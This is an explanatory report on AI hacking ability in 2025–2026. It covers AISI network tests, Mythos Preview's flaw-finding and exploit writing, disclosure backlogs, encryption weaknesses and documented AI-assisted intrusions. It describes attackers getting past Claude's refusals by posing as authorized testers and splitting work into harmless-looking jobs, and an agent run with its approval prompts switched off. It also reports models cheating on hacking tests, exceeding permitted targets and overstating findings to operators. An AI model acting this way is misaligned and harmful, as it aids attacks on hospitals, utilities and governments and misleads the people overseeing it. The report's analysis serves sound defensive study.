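AISI's newest network, "Doing Life", is similar to the office network but has some basic defenses. Every computer runs antivirus software, outdated communication protocols are switched off, and computers must sign their messages cryptographically so that an intruder can't alter them in transit. The attack has 23 steps.

By June 2026, no model AISI had tested could finish it. The furthest any of them got was step 21. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than the others, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

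The same models that often completed the attack on the undefended network never completed this one, and an organization can adopt all three measures without using AI. Yet an intruder that gets through 21 of 23 steps has already entered machines it should not have reached. Without the last steps it misses the testers' goal, such as stealing particular data, but a real criminal might be satisfied with less. AISI takes the result as some evidence that models can move through a small network with basic security when nobody is actively responding to them.

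In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that outside testers placed the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The model was good at escaping when the sandbox had known flaws or set-up mistakes, but it found no new way out when the sandbox was properly configured and its patches were up to date.

### The models of autumn 2026

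As of late October 2026, AISI had published no practice-network results for the models released that autumn. The closest evidence comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the model in cooperation with its developer, OpenAI.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same ten scenarios, each requiring a complete attack with planning and recovery from failed steps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On shorter exercises in attacking simulated networks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time. Irregular doesn't report how many steps these tests involve or how long they take humans, so the results can't be compared directly with AISI's.

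One ability that Irregular measured, avoiding detection, hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on these exercises and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. An attacker does not need this skill on an undefended practice network, but on a real network it could determine whether the attack succeeds. A model may therefore become much better at finishing practice attacks without improving as much against an organization that monitors its systems.

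OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of complete attack against well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's explanation of the rating refers to the first ability. Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, whose owners have closed as many openings as they can. The rating is therefore weaker evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra could take over a well-run company's network from start to finish.

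Developers' own tests have moved in the same direction. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag exercises because its models had nearly reached the maximum score, and most of the replacements it describes test finding flaws or building exploits. Anthropic's capability tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, also cover those skills and include no practice network. Such tests measure important parts of an attack, but they leave out moving through an organization's computers.

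### What an undefended network leaves out

On AISI's networks, security software may detect the intruder, but nobody acts on the detection. The model therefore does not need to avoid detection, and it can try again after failing. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. In a real company, the first failed attempt might lead staff to change passwords or disconnect the machine the intruder came from, which would make the next attempt harder.

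A simple calculation shows how much the missing response could matter. Suppose each of the 32 steps in the office attack had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the attack. A model that never made a mistake would still finish only about 72% of the time. At 5% per step, it would finish about 19% of the time. The 1% and 5% figures are invented, and real alarms don't work independently at each step. But a small change in the quality of the defense makes a large difference to the result, and AISI's tests don't measure that quality.

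The tests also leave out choosing a target and breaking in. The model starts inside the network with a stated objective, which the designers have made sure it can reach. A real attacker may spend days on a network where the objective can't be reached, or on machines that hold nothing of value.

Tests on a few handmade networks may also misrepresent how well models cope with unfamiliar ones. *RangeFactory* (2026) addresses this with a system that automatically builds practice networks by joining exercises that each contain a single vulnerability. The system produced 1,148 networks based on 287 chains of attack. Leading models did much better at breaking into the first machines than at using them to reach further sections of the network. This fits AISI's results, in which weaker models complete the early steps and then stall.

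Cheating also complicates these tests. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some agents looked up published solutions to the exercises, which no one attacking a real company would have. Agents may also break the rules in ways that make them more dangerous. OpenAI said that some agents in an AISI test begun in July 2026 went beyond the systems they had permission to attack.

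Some of these gaps may make the models look weaker than they are. Larger computing budgets would probably improve their results, and a criminal can pick the weakest of many organizations, while a tested model must attack the network it is given. AISI's results are most informative about organizations with security like that of its test networks, which have old software, reused passwords and nobody watching the alarms. They can't show what would happen at a bank with a security team on duty all night.

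### When the network fights back

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attacks on the same networks with and without defenders. Many of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes AI security agents, or CYBER RANGES, which supplies practice networks to governments and companies, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

AI agents first attacked undefended networks. They solved one small commercial exercise in 77 minutes, but captured only 52% of the hidden texts, or flags, on a larger network of 15 machines. On eight networks from MHBench, an open-source collection, they captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag on the small and medium-sized networks. They also took control of every professional training network they were given, including some that the supplier describes as military-grade.

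The researchers then added AI defenders that could strengthen the machines' security, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. They tried three arrangements on MHBench: a single agent guarding a computer at a critical point in the network, a separate agent on each computer, and one agent with administrator's rights over every machine.

With the most effective arrangement, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none on two of the networks, one with six machines and one with 30. On a professional network that imitated a military intelligence operation, the attacker took all 16 machines when the network was undefended and none when it was defended. The defense was only partly successful on an imitation company network, where the attacker advanced at a third of its earlier speed and captured 45% fewer machines.

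Active defense can evidently stop an attacker that would win on an undefended network, but it is less certain how well it would work in a real organization. The MHBench contests lasted only an hour, so a defender that held out might have lost to an attacker that kept trying for longer. The researchers also scored each contest by the flags or machines captured, which doesn't show whether ordinary staff could still do their work. A hospital, for example, can't let a defender switch off suspicious-looking machines without checking what they are for.

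The defenders were also AI agents, so the experiment is less informative for organizations that don't use AI than for those willing to use it for security. A technician could do some of the same work in advance, such as closing off unused services, but few small organizations could keep someone ready to respond within minutes at any hour. The experiment did not test human defenders, so we can't tell from its results how much of the improvement required AI.

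The defender did not always need to be as capable as the attacker. A smaller model called alias2-mini, which an organization can run on its own computers, captured no flags when it attacked the MHBench networks. When it defended those networks, it protected as many flags as Claude Opus 4.6 did. It finished its first round of security improvements in three to five minutes, while Opus 4.6 took four to fifteen. On the imitation company network, it detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. But it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

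## Flaws that AI has found in software and encryption everyone shares

AISI's testers chose the weaknesses in their practice networks, but ordinary software contains unintended flaws that can go unnoticed for decades. In 2026, AI models began finding these flaws by the thousand. Organizations that avoid AI have them too, because they run much the same software as everyone else.

A county hospital with no AI still uses operating systems, web browsers, network equipment and encryption. Many of these products include open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic started its search for flaws with open-source software because it runs in everything from office systems to critical infrastructure, and because small teams or volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists some of the projects in which its models have found flaws, including Linux, the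 database PostgreSQL, the health information system DHIS2, and open62541, which helps industrial machines exchange data.

Computer owners can't always tell what software they are running. In November 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. The flaw made OpenSSH accept any password that was long enough for some accounts. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), it mainly affected Alpine Linux, and the researcher who found it advised people to check the ready-made software packages they had downloaded. Other versions of Linux, such as Debian and Ubuntu, did not have the flaw. A flaw in shared software therefore exposes only those who run the faulty component in a vulnerable set-up.

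Even careful owners may be attacked before they can install a fix. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that attackers exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language used on web servers, several days before a fix came out on October 21.

When an AI model in a laboratory finds a bug in software that a hospital uses, the bug is already on the hospital's server. The discovery changes who knows about it, and the hospital becomes safer or less safe depending on whether it gets a fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

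### How Mythos Preview searched for flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how the company used the model to search for software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a closed-off environment with no internet access, and gave the model a short request to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported finding nothing or wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw.

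The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that handled data from the internet would come before one that only defined constants. The researchers then ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw. Afterward, another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

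They concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Existing tools detect these errors almost perfectly, so a false report from a model is unlikely to go unnoticed. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that someone can bypass. Mythos Preview found many of those too, but people had to do more of the checking.

The oldest flaw the AI found was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived so that the sender can repeat the rest. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. This was usually harmless, but the numbers restart from zero after about four billion, and the code compared two numbers wrongly if they were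 about two billion apart. An attacker could send a starting number that the code treated as both before the gap and after everything received so far. The code would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash the machine.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Since the search also produced several dozen other findings, each finding probably cost a few hundred dollars on average, not counting the time people spent checking them.

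FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, had contained another flaw for 16 years. The flaw appeared only when a video frame contained 65,536 slices, far more than any normal video has. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg heavily and missed it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzers as a precedent for AI as a defensive tool, and this example suggests that AI can find flaws that fuzzers are unlikely to reach. However, Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into an exploit.

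### From a flaw to a working exploit

The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine but not control it. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was much more serious. It affected computers that used FreeBSD to share files over a network. When such a computer checked a login request, it copied up to 400 bytes of the message into a space with only 96 bytes free. The excess could overwrite neighboring memory, including the part that determines which instructions run next.

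None of the usual operating system protections against this kind of error applied to this code. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit within several hours, with no human help after the initial request. The exploit let anyone who could reach a vulnerable machine over the internet take complete control of it without a password. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also exploited the flaw, but only with human guidance.

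Carlini and colleagues compared the models more systematically on the browser Firefox. They took flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and asked each model to turn them into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 cases. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws. The exploits worked against the JavaScript engine, but an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defenses to control the whole computer.

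In other tests, Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's several layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's access. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to gain full control of the machine. An intruder with only a clerk's account could use such an exploit to do the same.

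The model also found flaws in commercial browsers and operating systems whose source code is secret, by reconstructing approximate source code from the finished programs and searching it. Its users didn't need special skills. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it to find ways of taking over a computer remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is relevant to Murphy and Stone's argument that a shortage of skilled people had protected organizations with weak security.

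In April, outsiders could check very little of this. Software makers had not yet fixed over 99% of the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. For some flaws, they published digital fingerprints that will let readers confirm later that Anthropic already had the reports. They extrapolated their estimate of thousands of serious flaws from a sample. Professional reviewers had examined 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

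### How a published fix helps attackers

A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so organizations that install it late are safe only until an attacker builds an exploit.

Suppose a hypothetical utility installs fixes after 30 days. If a skilled attacker needs 20 days to build an exploit, the utility is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts that work to one day, the utility is exposed for 29 days, even though it updates as quickly as before.

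To test this ability, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that seemed exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts worked. These exploits give more power to an intruder already on the machine, and the two the researchers published require a setting that most well-secured machines disable. The model's training data may have included discussions of the flaws, although the researchers doubted that this explained its success.

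As AI finds more flaws, software makers publish more fixes. Microsoft averaged about 100 a month in 2025, but released 1,407 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. Few of the flaws seem to be used in attacks, though. Hackaday cites a count of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that received official identifiers in 2026, of which only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. A small utility can start by fixing the flaws on that list, but a flaw gets onto it only after someone has noticed an attack.

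Delaying a fix to avoid helping attackers is risky if other people can find the same flaw. OpenSSH's developers have seen AI tools identify several security bugs that another researcher then found independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, so everyone who uses the program will get more frequent updates.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave companies early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an effort to fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla had found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview and fixed them for one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

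A waterworks whose staff use Firefox gets those fixes when the browser updates, even if it has no interest in AI. This is Varian's best-shot case, and it works well when the software's maker has money and staff, and the updates install automatically.

Progress was slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic searched itself. The company publishes running totals, and the May figures can be compared with the latest ones because Coopersmith (2026) copied them into *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list.

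| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number without a known fix roughly tripled, because many more flaws were reported.

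The 5,087 reports are a small part of the 37,966 candidates, or possible flaws, that the models had generated by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines confirmed flaws to include duplicates and ones that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without outside review, so some of the 4,458 unfixed flaws may not be real.

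### Why so few flaws have been fixed

Anthropic gave three explanations in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing the fixes. Others had too much work, and several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

The 90-day period no longer explains much of the backlog. By November, maintainers had had more than five months to deal with the reports they received by May 22. Even if all 629 fixes were for those reports, the fixes would cover only 39% of the reports received by then. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, which might raise that percentage somewhat, but a large backlog would remain.

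Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he examined the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and counted 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 fixes. That is about a third of the number of fixes on the dashboard, but the ledger omits many details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,276 findings that Garrity accepted as real and distinct. The magazine instead compares them with all 37,966 candidates, most of which no human has reviewed.

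The experience of curl, a program that a huge number of other products use to transfer data, supports Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic in November. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed low-severity flaws. No outside firm had checked these reports, and they were wrong far more often than a maintainer might expect from the dashboard's 94.2%.

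Curl is an unusually hard test because many people and several AI tools had already searched its code, but it still had flaws. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project was bringing forward its October release to fix 22 flaws, including one he considered rather significant. Anthropic's results on curl may therefore reflect the limits of its search more than the safety of the code.

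Bruce Schneier had also doubted the early figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called it a "big problem" that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The later figures resolve some of his questions about what happened to the reports, but they can't show how Mythos compares with other models.

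For organizations that don't use AI, the slow pace of repair is more worrying than reassuring, because a hospital can't install a fix that doesn't exist. Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited almost none of the flaws from Glasswing, which is some comfort. But Anthropic keeps most of those flaws secret, so attackers would have to find them independently. Attackers with similar models may well be able to, since many of the duplicates in the ledger arose because Anthropic's models found the same flaw more than once.

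### How much smaller models can do

Glasswing is supposed to give defenders a head start, which makes sense only if attackers can't already do the same work with open-weight models. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort had evidence that they could do some of it. Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, so he has a commercial interest in showing that Mythos is not unique.

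In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller models the flawed FreeBSD function and an explanation of where its data came from, then asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw, including an open-weight model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight worked out the complete chain of errors, and another called the code secure.

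Showing a model the right function removes most of the search, because FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. At a reader's suggestion, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired version of the function. Most still reported a vulnerability, and a model that reports one in any code it is shown would also have flagged the original flaw.

In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to answer both objections. He built a simple scanner that gives a model one whole file at a time, then prompts the model to recheck its findings over several rounds. The models now had to find the FreeBSD flaw in 1,653 lines of code. This test used six models, not all the same as before, including some of OpenAI's closed models.

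| What the models saw | Runs that found the flaw | Runs that correctly cleared the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed function alone | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| The whole file, with repeated checks | 13 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The scanner missed the flaw more often but raised far fewer false alarms. This supports Fort's view that the system around a model can matter as much as the model. He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel with OpenAI's smallest model at the time, without telling it where to look. The scanner flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same file-sharing code where Mythos Preview had made its best-known discovery, and the team reported another that had apparently been there for 26 years.

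All of Fort's scans and tests cost under $100 in model usage fees, though people still had to separate the real flaws from the false alarms. The sample is small, and FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious the 26-year-old bug was. Even so, the result shows that finding old flaws in important software does not require a restricted model.

Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer in building exploits. The smaller models could explain how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none thought of sending a long program in pieces to fit the small space available, as Mythos Preview did. Some proposed alternatives, which Fort did not test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from about 15 sets of tests. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mostly because of its skill at building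 exploits, and was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and partners who search more will find more flaws even with the same tools.

Open-weight models may soon catch up with closed ones at building exploits. In July 2026, the chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later used Epoch AI's index to compare a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with the best closed ones. A lag of six to seven months, counted from April 2026, would have brought open-weight models level with Mythos Preview by early November. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

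Fort's results are a good argument against treating Mythos as the only source of danger, but they don't make the danger smaller. If cheap models can find many of the same flaws, keeping Mythos away from criminals protects a hospital less than Anthropic hoped, although criminals still need a stronger model or a skilled person to build the harder exploits. Volunteers who maintain software can also use these cheap models, but they may need help fixing flaws more than they need additional reports.

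### Weaknesses in encryption itself

Encryption is the most widely shared dependency. It keeps passwords and medical records secret as they travel across the internet and lets a browser check that a bank's website is genuine. AI has found two kinds of problems with it.

One kind of flaw is an ordinary programming mistake. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It made it possible to forge the certificates that identify websites, and according to Anthropic, an attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank or email site that looked perfectly genuine. The encryption method was sound, so wolfSSL's developers could fix the problem in their code, and products using other libraries were not affected.

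The other kind of flaw is a weakness in the mathematics. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together. A faster way to solve one of these problems would weaken every product that relies on that problem, even if the product's programmers made no mistakes. Because nobody can repair the mathematics, the products would have to switch to another method of encryption.

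In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found by Anthropic's models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not disclose their methods or name the affected algorithms.

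They also said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break many older ones. The new standards use different mathematics, so organizations already have something to switch to.

A few days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had described the discoveries more strongly, as a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The two descriptions are compatible because an attacker who can't read a message today can store it and wait for a better method. The NSA warned that attackers were already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet*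 reported. Unlike a one-time password, a patient's medical history may still be sensitive in 20 years. Changing the encryption later will not protect copies that attackers already have.

Secrecy gives everyone some time to change, but it is hard to know how much. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they acknowledged in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Someone else could make the same discovery without announcing it.

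The cryptographer Matthew Green is more hopeful. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted him as saying that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to post-quantum methods and AI could expose the bad ones before people depended on them. Anthropic did this with HAWK, finding the weakness while the method was still a candidate. The December findings fit Green's view less well because they affect methods that people already depend on. He also made an exception in case AI might undermine all the hard problems on which encryption relies, but nothing in the joint statement suggests that this has happened.

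Refusing AI does not protect an organization from a mathematical weakness of this kind. The organization has to change its encryption, and much of that work is up to its suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have large engineering staffs, plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. A hospital may get new encryption in its browsers through ordinary updates, but its scanners and door locks will need new software from their makers. A waterworks might have a pump controller that can't accept new encryption, and would then have to replace it or keep it off any network that outsiders can reach.

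## Attacks in which people used AI to break into ordinary organizations

In the best-documented break-ins with AI, the attackers mostly relied on weak passwords, outdated software and publicly available hacking tools, and rarely needed a newly discovered flaw. They used AI for the slow work of searching networks, writing scripts and trying again when something failed. People directed all of these attacks, unlike the intrusions that AI agents carried out without anyone ordering them.

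### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group was using its model Claude to spy on organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

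The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source hacking tools. They built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as the weakness of training models to refuse harmful requests. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real security companies and were testing defenses.

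A person began each attack by naming the target. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for a vulnerability, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work. A person then approved the exploit, and Claude used it to get in and started exploring the internal network. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

With further approval, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other machines, and searched databases for anything valuable. In one database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and deciding what to take. The stolen data included account details and system settings. Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

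Anthropic does not name the victims or say whether any of them used AI. The method it describes would work either way, because the attacker exploits a flaw in a system that outsiders can reach and then uses stolen passwords.

### How much Claude did by itself

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently, but doesn't explain how it measured this. It believes the attack was the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. In its two timed examples, people account for only about 3 to 5% of the working time. But they chose the targets, approved the exploits and decided what to steal. The attack didn't run by itself, because it had to wait for a person's approval at each of these points, even if the approval took only a few minutes.

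Part of Anthropic's evidence is the campaign's speed. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person to have typed every command. But not all of the automation came from Claude's own judgment. The attackers' framework, which people had designed, also did some of the coordinating. It kept track of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results.

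Claude often exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could do little to check the account because Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, does include such traces for several groups. By then, Anthropic had seen every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone, operate in the same way. In most of the hacking operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the work while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.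 This makes the 2025 account more believable, though both accounts come from the same company.

### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

A much less skilled attacker got into far more systems a few months later. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that was probably after money. The attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. FortiGate is a brand of firewall, which controls the traffic entering and leaving a network. Many organizations also use these devices to let staff connect from home.

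The attacker tried commonly used passwords on firewalls whose owners had left the administrators' login page open to the internet, protected only by a password. AWS found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. Each firewall's settings revealed the layout of the internal network and passwords for remote access. The attacker used AI to write scripts that decoded and sorted this information.

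The attacker could now connect as if they were an employee. They tried to take over Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and passwords on many Windows networks, and copied its entire password database in several organizations. They also tried to get into the backup servers, which ransomware criminals often disable first so that victims can't restore their files. AWS interpreted this as preparation for ransomware but did not report that any followed.

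AI did more of the planning and programming than in most earlier crimes of this kind, but the attacker remained closely involved. They had AI write step-by-step plans with estimated success rates. They once gave a model the full internal map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. When conditions differed from the plan, the attacker struggled to adapt. Their notes record repeated failures against machines whose owners had installed fixes or closed unneeded connections, and they usually moved on to an easier victim.

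The number of organizations affected is unknown, because some owned several of the 600 devices. AWS does not say whether the victims used AI. The campaign fits Murphy and Stone's argument that cheap AI labor would expose organizations that skilled criminals had not bothered to attack. AWS thinks an operation on this scale would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, but it did not measure this, and criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before they had AI.

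### A water utility in Monterrey

Around the same time, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government organizations. The security company Trend Micro found conversations between the attacker and the agent on a server the attacker had left unsecured. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* reports that the attacker broke into six government bodies in nine days, from December 27, 2025 to January 4, 2026. The attacker usually got in by scanning a target's web servers for vulnerabilities and installing a small program that accepted commands from outside.

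The campaign also reached the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 files from this attack, most of them AI-written scripts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* does not say how the attacker got into the utility's office network in January, or whether the utility used AI.

The attacker then told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude found a server that passes data between the office computers and the systems that monitor and control the water equipment. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had been looking for such systems or knew much about them. Claude identified the server's purpose and classified it as an important target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of factory passwords and passwords connected with the utility, and tried them in a large automated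 attack. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

A person ordered the break-in in Monterrey, and Claude picked out the water controls as a target within it. A password stopped the attempt to reach them from the office computers, but the attempt shows that an attacker no longer needs to know what to look for. AISI tests the same move from office computers to industrial controls in its "Cooling Tower" network.

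Trend Micro found that the attacker still took an active part, mainly using the agent as an assistant and interrupting to correct it when it went in the wrong direction. Claude frequently refused to help when the attacker identified the target as a government body. After several attempts, the attacker got past these refusals by describing the work as an authorized security test. Claude eventually wrote much of the attacker's software for targeting the utility, including a 17,000-line program with 49 parts for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines.

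Across the campaign, the attacker stole large amounts of government data and civilian records, but some victims had security good enough that the agent found no way to move further into their networks. Dragos thinks public discussion has at times exaggerated the danger of autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure. It had not seen attackers who could carry out such attacks in its own investigations, and the models it examined used known techniques, only faster.

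### Thailand's Finance Ministry

In July 2026, investigators found an ongoing attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The attacker had left three folders on a server in Hong Kong open to anyone. They held 585 files of malicious software, stolen passwords and records of an AI agent's work. The security company Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, a security researcher and journalist, notified the Thai authorities and then published an analysis, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026).

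Hermes is a free, open-source agent that anyone can run on their own computer. It normally asks its user to approve potentially dangerous commands, but this attacker had turned off those requests. People made the main decisions earlier, when they chose the ministry and set the agent to work on its network.

Five files record what Hermes did. It looked for ways to gain more rights on the ministry's machines and listed the services and programs running on them. It also searched a folder belonging to the Office of the Permanent Secretary, where it found staff evaluations and personnel records going back to 2012. The investigators found no evidence that these documents had left the network.

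The attackers had certainly broken in, since they had hidden a program on one of the ministry's web servers that let them send commands to the server. They had also prepared scripts for the ministry's email and data systems. Several scripts relied on factory passwords or on a default setting that accepts any password. One exploit targeted a web server that came with Windows Server 2003, and it contained details specific to the ministry's internal network. It is less certain how many of these scripts worked.

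Hunt.io and Diachenko conclude that Hermes "largely" drove the attack, a somewhat stronger claim than the five files support. The files cover exploration of machines the attackers could already use. They do not show that Hermes first broke in or installed the hidden program, and the investigators could not determine how the attackers got in. Nothing in their account suggests that the ministry's own use of AI played a part. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry did not publicly acknowledge the attack or respond to a request for comment.

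### Ransomware in British schools

The most detailed case from late 2026 involves a group of British schools with linked computer networks. The attackers used ransomware called 3AM, whose makers supply it to other criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics* (2026) reports that the attack lasted from September 10 to 19 and encrypted 37 machines.

No one knows how the attackers got in. They first took passwords from the schools' backup system, then used an administrator's password to send commands to other machines. On September 14, they created two hidden administrator accounts. They then copied 40 financial files and sent them out of the network. On September 19, they spent about three hours connecting three of the schools' separate Windows networks so that a hidden account from one would work in the others.

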